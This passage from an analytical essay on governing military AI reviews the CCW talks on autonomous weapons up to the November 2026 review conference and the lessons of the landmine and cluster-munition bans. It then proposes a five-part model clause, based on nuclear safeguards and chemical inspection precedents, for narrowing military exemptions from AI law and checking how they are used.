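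In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That statement does not limit AI, but it shows that the three governments can still agree on a written text.

### What the texts have changed

The diplomatic effects are the easiest to trace. The UN resolutions that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored in 2024 and 2025 took ideas from the summits to a wider group of states, and the second called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Kenya hosted regional consultations for Africa in 2024 and 2025. At A Coruña, UNIDIR (2026) and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies, with collaborators including Microsoft and Hitachi America. Governments could use these guidelines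 when buying military AI.

It is much harder to show that a declaration changed how a military buys, trains or fights. In the American case, existing policy mostly shaped the declaration. Steene and Jenks trace the declaration's measure on bias to a principle the Pentagon had already adopted, and the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 are also older than the declaration. Britain's JSP 936 appeared two months after the Seoul summit, but its principles date from 2022. Both militaries might have done the same without any international text.

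Better evidence would come from a state that had no policy on military AI before it endorsed one of these documents. If Ghana or Panama, both on the Spanish list, began to require test results in defence contracts and cited the A Coruña text as the reason, the change could be credited partly to the text. UNIDIR's summary of the regional consultations covers national policies and how much weight buyers give to assurance for different kinds of military AI, and could serve as a baseline for a later comparison. The effect on armies is still unproven, but a lack of public statements from defence ministries would not disprove it, because they rarely publish contract terms or explain where a training rule came from.

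The A Coruña text makes the comparison easier than earlier texts do. A journalist or member of parliament could ask each of the 45 governments for the name of its coordinating official, the testing clause in its procurement rules and the date it put each in place. A government that had neither named an official nor adopted a clause after two years would have done little to act on its endorsement.

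Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons worry that declarations take the place of binding rules. A government under pressure to accept a ban can point to its endorsement of a declaration and claim that it is already acting. The American declaration is well suited to this because it adds no legal obligations and forbids no weapon.

Non-binding agreements probably do little to discourage states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they give other states something easier to sign. Austria, one of the leading advocates of a treaty at the UN talks, also agreed to chair a working group under the American declaration and endorsed the A Coruña text. The REAIM texts acknowledge the UN talks, and the summits' own commission called for a binding nuclear agreement. The A Coruña text, which governments had to agree on, left that proposal out. The United States still declined to sign even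 this non-binding text in 2026.

A declaration can still be useful to a legislature that is deciding whether to exempt its army from a civilian law. A defence minister who has endorsed the American measures has already accepted that every military AI system should have a defined use, testing throughout its life, and trained operators. That minister would find it awkward to argue that making these requirements conditions of the exemption would endanger the country.

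## Negotiating binding limits on autonomous weapons

Some governments want more than declarations and have spent over a decade trying to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Like the duty to review new weapons, a treaty would bind armed forces that civilian AI laws exempt. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. States add rules for particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, in separate protocols.

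The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Three of those five have never joined the protocol that requires weapons reviews, so the convention covers armies that other treaties do not. But its parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. They have sometimes agreed on a firm rule, as in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people and the United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban. Armies expected little advantage in battle from those lasers, however, and they expect a great deal from autonomous weapons.

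Most states favour a two-part approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC would ban those whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly. Its proposal would prohibit a drone that targets soldiers but allow, within limits, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

### What the experts agreed in September

A group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days over three years to draft "elements of an instrument", which it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an unofficial machine transcript of a meeting the following week, records how the chair and the delegations described the result.

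The elements describe what makes a weapon a lethal autonomous weapon system, which the group had previously failed to agree on. They confirm that the law of armed conflict applies to such weapons. They require human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and list measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise that judgment and control "directly or indirectly", so the requirement looks as flexible as the one in Directive 3000.09.

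Negotiators cut much from the text in the last week of talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Norway regretted losing a requirement that a person authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland regretted losing the legal review of weapons after modification. Both requirements would have helped with weapons that keep changing, such as a drone whose supplier retrains it every month.

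The loss of the ethical language may matter most for delegation, because an ethical objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill would hold however accurate the software became. The agreed text requires human judgment only as a means of complying with the law, and, as with weapons reviews, that reason weakens as software becomes more accurate.

Delegations also disagreed about whether the text they had adopted kept the two-part structure of bans and regulations. France and Spain thought it did, but Cuba regretted that it did not. Brazil said the group had diluted the language on prohibitions.

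### Two more years

The CCW's parties review the convention every five years, and the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. Campaigners wanted the negotiators to finish within a year, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. Russian objections over procedure forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026). Delegates reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November, after all-night talks.

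The compromise gives the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described it as a mandate "for high contracting parties to elaborate within two years", and the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, spoke of "the elaboration of an international instrument", according to Anews. The group will work on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and on other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

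The choice of verb was deliberate, since some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Thöni. Yeni Şafak reports that they accepted "develop" instead, but it was relaying a French-language Swiss broadcaster, so "develop" and "elaborate" may be translations of the same word. Either way, ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) overstates the agreement in reporting that the 128 states agreed to open formal negotiations.

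The mandate still goes further than the last one, which asked only for elements of an instrument, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself. Nakamitsu is right that the path to a binding text is "still open", but the parties could choose a set of guidelines instead, and they will decide by consensus. A binding protocol by 2028 is unlikely unless Russia and the United States change their positions.

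### The positions and the reasons for them

Russia gave the clearest refusal at the September meeting. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, saying that existing law already applies in full and that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm. The delegate also said each state should decide for itself how people control these weapons. The claim about civilian harm may prove correct for some weapons, but a government that believes this should find it easy to promise that its weapons will be reliable. Russia was among the states whose changes weakened a text that had contained language on reliability.

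The American delegation did not reject an instrument outright in September. It wanted more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review, and it asked for a mandate of several years with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges of national practice. The United States got the several years but still opposed binding rules, and it gave no reason in its September statement. One likely reason is that Directive 3000.09 forbids no particular weapon and the Pentagon can revise it, while a protocol could ban specific weapons and keep the Pentagon from revising the rules.

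Israel gave even less explanation. Its delegate praised the CCW as the right forum and stressed that the September text leaves open what legal form an instrument should take. According to ABC Color, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the states that held up the November talks, mainly because they opposed a binding result.

China has not committed itself either way. It told the September meeting that it supports developing rules on new technologies within the convention and hoped for a mandate every party could accept. Reports from Geneva do not list it among the states that blocked binding rules. Because Russia and the United States objected, China did not have to show whether it would accept a ban on its own weapons.

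The seven proposing states mainly argued against further delay. Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand said that the experts had finished discussing and should negotiate. Austria added that without negotiations, each state would apply its own interpretation of the law. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press. Panama doubted that another round of the same discussions was worth its cost, and suggested limiting any such round to five days of meetings.

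The United States asked for more time, and the ICRC replied that negotiators can settle the open questions while they negotiate. Most treaties come about that way, and the American request would be more persuasive if the United States had said it would accept a binding text once the experts had finished.

Singapore made a better case for patience. Its delegate agreed that many people consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but argued that such a treaty could hardly be effective without the states that build and use these weapons. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions offer a partial test of that argument, because the largest military powers never joined them.

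### Taking the talks elsewhere

Supporters of a treaty can also pursue it in other forums. In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The other 25 members abstained or did not vote.

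A General Assembly resolution cannot oblige a state to give up a weapon, but the Assembly can convene a conference or adopt a treaty text by vote. It did both for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text, and within a week the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. States can also negotiate outside the UN, under rules the participants set.

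| Route | How states adopt the text | Precedent | Did the largest military powers join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Consensus | Blinding lasers, 1995 | The United States, Russia and China did |
| General Assembly | Vote | Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | China did; the United States signed but never ratified; Russia stayed out |
| General Assembly | Vote | Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | No state with nuclear weapons did |
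| Outside the UN | Rules set by the willing | Landmines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008 | None of the three did |

Fewer governments would move the talks out of the CCW than the 163 votes suggest. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke in favor of a treaty at the November conference, according to another Anews report. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks, because competing forums could deepen divisions. India and South Korea gave similar warnings, and Russia called discussion elsewhere counterproductive. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028, which is perhaps partly why it appeals to opponents of a treaty.

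Panama also raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. By September, 70 of the 128 parties supported negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots figures cited by Human Rights Watch, and 65 would be enough to call the conference. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus, so one opponent could probably still block it.

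### What the landmine and cluster-munition bans did

States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) because they were disappointed with its results. In 1996, the CCW's parties agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. Canada then invited states that wanted a ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, to negotiate one. They signed it in Ottawa fourteen months later. In 2006, the CCW's review conference failed to agree on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often fail to explode on impact. Norway then led a similar process that produced a treaty banning them in 2008.

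The landmine treaty had its clearest effect on its members, which destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Its effect on outsiders is harder to establish. The United States never joined, but its only use of anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 President Obama prohibited their use outside the Korean peninsula. The treaty may have encouraged this restraint but cannot have started it, because the American export ban dates from 1992, before the treaty existed. Presidents could also reverse the restraint. President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 but approved sending such mines to Ukraine, a treaty member, in November 2024.

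American policy on cluster munitions followed a similar course. In 2008 the Pentagon promised to stop using all but the most reliable types after 2018, but in 2017 it dropped the deadline. The last American manufacturer stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, partly because it had become hard to get approval for foreign sales. A treaty can thus affect a holdout through its suppliers. But the United States still had large stocks, and began sending some to Ukraine in 2023.

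The bans on landmines and cluster munitions did not restrain states that did not join and badly wanted the weapons. Russia, which is outside both treaties, has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022 and has used cluster munitions throughout the war. Myanmar's army, also outside both treaties, has laid mines for decades.

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Later that year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They wanted the option of mining their borders against Russia's army, which the treaty does not bind. Singapore's argument fits these states well. But the landmine treaty had been in force for a quarter of a century before any state left, and most of its more than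 160 members have no such neighbour.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because withdrawal from the landmine treaty takes effect after six months, and a state that is at war by then remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for. The wartime clause is meant to stop states from abandoning a rule just when it matters, but it also gives a state that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. The CCW has a similar clause, so a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would create the same incentive.

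Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to ban without the major powers than mines were. Anyone who digs up a mine can see what it is and often who made it. A drone that chose its own target may look exactly like one whose operator chose the target, and an army can switch between the two with a software update. Autonomy may also be worth more in a large war than mines were to the United States, which had other ways to defend territory. I therefore doubt that a treaty would restrain Washington or Moscow much if they rejected it. It could have more influence on smaller armies and the companies that sell to them. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This may be because it expects to keep its self-steering drones, whose targets a person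 still chooses.

### What a weapons treaty would leave out

Even a strong protocol on autonomous weapons would govern only one kind of military delegation. Almost all the other tasks that armies delegate to AI take place before anyone fires.

Suppose an army uses AI to plan an offensive. One program selects which intercepted calls an analyst hears. Another drafts the plan and chooses the route, a third allocates fuel and shells among the brigades, and a fourth ranks the targets and recommends when to attack. Because an officer approves each strike, none of the weapons is autonomous and the army complies with a treaty limiting such weapons, even though people may have decided very little about the battle.

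Campaigners know that a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out other military uses of AI. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) mentions reports that link military AI more broadly to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza, but the treaty it asks for is about autonomous weapons. The ICRC's language is broader. In *ICRC president*, Spoljaric (2026) told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. That would cover targeting and planning software, but not administrative systems such as payroll.

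There are good reasons to limit the treaty to autonomous weapons. The experts needed more than ten years to agree on a description of those weapons, and "planning software" would be harder to define, since the term could cover a spreadsheet. Inspectors would struggle to check how a headquarters uses its computers. Much planning software is also harmless, and a program that schedules lorries may free soldiers for work that needs judgment.

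A treaty on weapons does little to address the concern that Kulveit and colleagues raise about losing soldiers who can refuse orders. A government that turns its army against its own people also relies on analysts, drivers and quartermasters, who can refuse to help. A rule that requires a person to fire the weapon preserves that person's ability to refuse, but it still lets the army automate the other jobs.

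The treaty might not apply to that government's weapons either. The CCW covers armed conflict, and Human Rights Watch reports that the September text narrowed the instrument's scope from all international law to the law of armed conflict. The treaty would probably not cover police who used autonomous weapons on protesters. The ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force* reports that Spoljaric raised the use of such weapons in law enforcement in May 2025. Human rights law would still apply to the police, but a state can suspend parts of it in an emergency.

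A legislature should be cautious when someone defends a military exemption by pointing to the Geneva negotiations, as defenders of the EU's exclusion have done. Those negotiations cover only autonomous weapons and will not produce a binding instrument before 2028.

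## Writing a narrower exemption and checking it

A legislature that limits AI delegation before 2028 will have to write its military exemption without a weapons treaty to rely on. The illustrative clause below is a starting point for a national law that keeps certain decisions with people and requires testing, records and human oversight for AI systems that help make them. Each of the clause's five parts is based on a rule that governments have already accepted for ships, chemicals or uranium.

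### A model clause in five parts

> (1) This Act does not apply to the use of an AI system by or for the armed forces or an intelligence service while the purpose of that use is to (a) defend forces, bases or military networks against attack, (b) plan or carry out operations in an armed conflict, or (c) collect or analyse foreign intelligence. Administration is never one of these purposes, and neither is training that affects civilians.

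The short list follows the Chemical Weapons Convention. The list applies to each use of a system, so the same program can be exempt in an operations room and covered by the limits in a personnel office.

Commanders can fairly object that no list written in peacetime will cover everything the next war requires. Listing purposes instead of technologies answers much of this objection, because a drone that steers itself through jamming falls under (b) even if nobody had thought of it when parliament voted. For a new purpose, a minister could extend the list by an order that lapses after 90 days unless parliament approves it. Domestic security services have a complaint that is harder to answer, since the list leaves out terrorism at home. If a legislature adds that purpose, it should require a judge's approval before each use, because the surveillance would fall on the country's own residents.

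> (2) During an exempt use, the service must still act consistently with this Act as far as practicable without impairing operations. If it departs from a duty, it must record which duty and why.

The first sentence comes from the treaty wording for warships. The second adds a written record, which the treaties do not require. For example, an army that uses software to recommend targets could limit how many recommendations each officer handles in a shift while it plans a campaign over several weeks. If it dropped that limit during an enemy breakthrough, it would have to write down the reason.

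The military's best argument against this part is that lawyers would have months to judge what an officer did in seconds, and officers who expected this might hesitate. The duty should therefore fall on the service when it sets up a system and its procedures, not on the person using it under fire. One recorded reason, such as a jammed radio link, could cover a class of situations. The inspector described below should be able to reject a reason so general that it would excuse every use.

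A duty that applies only as far as is "practicable" cannot guarantee that a person chooses every human target. A legislature that wants that guarantee has to write a separate prohibition without that qualifier.

> (3) This Act applies in full, without any transition period, as soon as anyone uses the system, or a copy or modified version of it, for another purpose. Before then, the service must give the new user, or an assessor with security clearance, the records this Act requires.

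This part comes from INFCIRC/153, the standard text for agreements under which states without nuclear weapons accept international inspection. In the copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, ordinary inspection rules "shall again apply as soon as" nuclear material returns to peaceful use. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the model clause requires the army to hand over its records and gives older systems no extra time.

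An army could object that it cannot wait weeks for paperwork before lending image-analysis software to rescuers after an earthquake, and that the training data might reveal what its satellites can see. An emergency authorisation, which the rescuers must request within 24 hours, would avoid the delay. The cleared assessor would protect this information by reading the records and telling the borrower only whether the system meets the law and under what limits. Some armies would probably still lend less, which would be a loss after an earthquake, though many legislators would welcome less lending of surveillance software.

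> (4) Each service must keep a classified register of its exempt uses. For each use, the register must record the system and version, the purpose, the dates, the decisions that people no longer make and any departure under (2). The service must notify the inspector before a use begins or, if that is impossible, within eight days. Giving notice does not oblige the service to wait for approval.

Under INFCIRC/153, a state that withdraws uranium for a military use must inform the inspectors and report the total quantity and composition, without revealing anything classified about the military activity. Similarly, a register for AI lets an inspector tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

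Foreign spies would also want to steal the register, because a list of the decisions that people no longer make would show an enemy where decoys might work. Keeping a separate register for each service, offline and on its own premises, would limit the damage from any one theft. The inspector can read the registers there without taking a copy, as INFCIRC/153 allows for sensitive design information. The register also leaves out how well a system performs. Some risk remains, but armies already accept a similar risk when they write down their war plans.

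> (5) An entry lapses after two years unless the minister reads the inspector's report on it and then renews it. If the report is late, the entry continues until the minister has received it. Each year the inspector must publish the number of entries, renewals, late notices and breaches. Parliament must review the list in (1) every five years.

Under INFCIRC/153, an arrangement must identify, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which ordinary inspection stops. Montreal Protocol members also set how long each essential use could last. With a deadline, someone outside the unit has to ask whether the unit still needs the exemption. American national emergencies have lasted for decades through routine renewal. Requiring the inspector's report makes it harder to renew an exemption that way.

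The armed forces will point out that a weapon can stay in service for thirty years, and that suppliers may not invest in one whose legal basis lasts only two years. But when an entry lapses, the army can keep the system and use it under the ordinary law. A gun that shoots down missiles could be practically useless if a person had to approve each shot, so a drafter could set a ten-year period for defensive systems that fire only at objects.

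These five parts do little to reduce the military gain in the worked game. A sixth part could bar the armed services from buying from a company that a court has found to have broken the civilian rules. In wartime that might cut an army off from its only supplier, so the ban would need to allow waivers and require that the number granted be published.

### Four systems under two exemptions

The table compares the model clause with a blanket exemption for "all matters of defence and national security", applying each to the four systems used earlier to test the EU's exclusion.

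| System | Blanket exemption | Model clause |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model that hospitals use and a defence ministry uses to summarise intelligence | Hospital use covered; everything the ministry does with it exempt, including staff appraisals | Hospital use covered; summaries of foreign intelligence exempt, with a register entry; staff appraisals covered |
| Surveillance system that an army bought to watch its bases and lends to the police | Army use exempt; police can claim the exemption by calling an operation national security | Army use exempt while it guards against attack; police use covered from the first day, and the army must supply records |
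| Agent that schedules workers in a defence contractor's factory | Contractor can argue that making ammunition is a defence matter | Covered, because scheduling is administration |
| Tool that recommends targets to an army officer | Exempt, and nobody need record anything | Exempt in an armed conflict, but the army must preserve the officer's judgment where practicable, register the tool and renew the entry |

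The clause makes the most difference to police and workers and the least to targeting, where an army that writes down plausible reasons could delegate almost as much as under a blanket exemption.

A protest at the gates of a base would be a hard case. The army's cameras are exempt while it uses them to watch for an attack. If it uses them to identify the demonstrators and passes the names to the police, the purpose has changed and the law applies. To notice the change, an inspector would have to find out what the software did with the faces.

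### Paragraph 14 and the submarines

The nuclear rule that supplies much of the clause is more than fifty years old, and no state has yet used it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a system of accounting and inspection, called "safeguards", to check that states without nuclear weapons do not turn uranium or plutonium into bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires these states to accept safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities. *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) explains that the treaty does not forbid military uses other than explosives, so a state may power a submarine with uranium.

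Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 requires the state to inform the agency of the activity. The state must also make clear that the use breaks no promise to keep the material peaceful, and that none of the material will go into weapons while it is exempt. The state and the agency then agree on timing, procedures and reports. The agency's director general had proposed that its Board of Governors approve each arrangement, but the drafting committee rejected this. According to Mayhew, its members wanted arrangements to be quick, and thought that no state should be able to block a use the treaty allowed.

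In November 2026, Australia, Brazil and South Korea were all discussing arrangements, and no country had concluded one, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Their submarines raise different problems for inspectors. Australia will receive weapons-grade fuel from the United States or Britain inside welded reactor units that never need refuelling, so inspectors will have only a few sealed objects to track. South Korea plans to make its own fuel from imported uranium enriched to at most 20 percent. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to more than 90 percent, but the Korean material will be harder to track because it will pass through domestic factories before it reaches a submarine.

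In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, calls paragraph 14 a loophole that will put thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium completely outside the agency's accounting. The agency treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one bomb, so a thousand kilograms would be enough for forty. Rauf's "completely" goes too far, since the state has to report quantities, but the agency cannot easily check those reports while the fuel is at sea. In *Agenda item 11* (2026), Australia's Permanent Mission in Vienna promised, on behalf of all three partners in the Australian project, that the agency would be able to confirm that Australia had not diverted any declared material. The statement does not explain how inspectors would do this for a submarine on patrol.

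Governments also disagree about whose consent is needed. On 18 November 2026 China's ambassador told the board that it and all the agency's members should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel. The United States answered that the agency already has the authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The director general intends to send any finished arrangement to the board "for appropriate action", which may or may not mean a vote. The drafters of the safeguards rules thought they had settled this question in the early 1970s. A drafter of an AI exemption should therefore state explicitly whether notice needs approval, as part (4) does, and try the procedure on a minor system before a contentious one arrives.

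Much of the pressure on South Korea to cooperate has so far come from its need for fuel. A foreign ministry official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the talks with the agency went badly. A government that exports military AI could similarly require the buyer to accept an inspector.

### Inspecting a site without seeing everything

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member country, including a military site that the government would rather keep closed. Rules published by the OPCW, the convention's inspection body, require the host to provide access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they can log and photograph vehicles leaving the site, which makes it harder to drive evidence away. The inspection can last up to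 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

Under "managed access", the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to testing whether listed chemicals are present. It may also have the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover. It may not use national security to conceal a breach.

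Some of these techniques would suit software. Instead of testing for listed chemicals, an inspector could check the logs against a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the software added anyone to a target list before an officer had opened the file. The inspector could also select log entries at random. If 5 percent of the entries in a long log break the rules, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent do, the chance falls to about 45 percent. But a host that may log off its computers can block access to what an AI inspector most needs to examine. Inspection rules for AI would have to drop that right and let the inspector run queries on the army's own machines while an officer watches.

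No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although governments have practised the procedure in exercises. One likely reason is that a mistaken accusation harms the accusing government's diplomatic relations. A domestic inspector should therefore be able to pick systems at random, without alleging a violation.

### A domestic inspector with security clearance

Britain has an inspector of this kind for surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, is a retired senior judge. His office oversees more than 600 public authorities, including the intelligence services, according to a government statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Judicial commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect, except in urgent cases. Inspectors then examine how the agencies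 used their powers. The government described the commissioner's report covering 2024 as positive.

Other findings have been much more critical. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told Leveson's predecessor that it had stored and copied intercepted data without proper controls. He concluded that its handling of the data had been unlawful and examined its warrant applications more strictly. In July 2026, IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) reported on an inquiry into how the High Court and a tribunal had received false evidence in proceedings about an MI5 informant. The inquiry found "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct.

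Routine inspection uncovered neither problem. MI5 reported the data failings itself, years after some of its staff had learned of them, and a BBC journalist's records exposed the false evidence. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes similar episodes in arms control. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that has no inspectors. A law with a cleared inspector should therefore also protect soldiers, analysts and contractors who report a hidden use to that inspector.

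Oversight bodies have started to examine how security agencies use AI. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) is an unclassified summary of the inspector-general's review of New Zealand's two intelligence agencies. In October 2025, the chair of Canada's national-security review agency told ministers that it was opening a review of how departments use and govern AI in security and intelligence work. Deschamps (2025), in *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, wrote that the agency has access to all information the departments hold, including classified material, except Cabinet confidences, and that it might inspect some technical systems itself.

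The Canadian letter went to the defence minister, among others, but the review concerns security and intelligence activities. The British commissioner oversees surveillance powers. A country that adopted the model clause would also have to give such a body authority over targeting and other military software, and hire engineers who can read the logs.

### Why software is harder to track than uranium

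Nuclear inspectors weigh and measure material to check the state's records of how much enters and leaves each area, so they can tell if enough uranium has been removed. This method would not detect a technician copying a targeting program onto a laptop, because the original stays in place. The IAEA also collects environmental samples, which can pick up traces of undeclared nuclear work, but copying a file leaves no residue to sample.

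AI has no equivalent of the 25-kilogram threshold, since one copy can be as useful as a hundred. Paragraph 14 also assumes that a given piece of uranium is in either military or peaceful use, but a program can be in both at once. A system that guards a base can start tracking protesters after someone connects another camera or loads a different list of faces. By the time an inspector arrives a month later, it may be guarding the base again, and without a log the inspector may not learn of the change.

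Software is easier to check than uranium in some ways. It can record each use automatically. An inspector can compare a digital fingerprint of the version in use with the one in the register, and can rerun a stored version on old data to see what it recommended. These checks work only on systems that the service has declared and on logs that nobody has altered.

The inspector has to look for indirect signs of an undeclared copy, or of officers using a declared system carelessly. If five officers sign off 2,000 recommended targets in a forty-hour week, they have had about six minutes for each, and an inspector can work that out without opening the software. Bills for computing power, supplier contracts and police arrests with no recorded source could also prompt questions.

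### What verification proposals have demonstrated

A rival government has little reason to trust another country's cleared inspector, even though that country's parliament may. Wasil and colleagues describe how the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces under the START treaties, until Russia halted the visits in 2022. Since 2025, researchers have proposed ways for states to check one another's AI, though armed forces have not been their main concern.

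*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys verification methods that might work against a government willing to spend billions of dollars on secretly breaking an agreement. That assumption is suitably pessimistic for military AI, but the survey concentrates on general-purpose systems and leaves autonomous weapons to other agreements.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers, among other rules, a restriction on the most advanced models specialised for military purposes. Negotiators might define this restriction through training data, for example by limiting the use of data about weapons. The paper's verification methods include security features inside AI chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. These should allow inspectors to check a rule covering 90 percent of a large model's training data,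 but not necessarily one covering all of it, because a developer could break the rule for the remainder with very little computing power.

That gap is serious for military AI. A ministry could train a large model within the rules and then use a small set of secret data to adapt it to military work. Many military tasks don't need a large model, and the proposal accepts that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow uses. The software a drone uses to recognise missile launchers would probably escape this kind of monitoring.

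Both works survey options rather than report trials. When the proposals appeared, many of the chip features and monitoring devices had not been built or tested against a determined opponent. These tools look most useful for agreements that limit the training of very large models, such as the pause that Gan analyses, and least useful for the purposes listed in part (1). For those purposes, the GAO's more modest audit of Pentagon projects is a better precedent.

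A government could get better evidence at little expense by having its army run a registered surveillance system for three months and secretly plant some forbidden uses, a few in the logs and a few on unregistered copies. The inspector would then try to find them. The proportion found would give parliament a first estimate of how well the register and inspections detect forbidden uses, and the army would not have to reveal a real operation.
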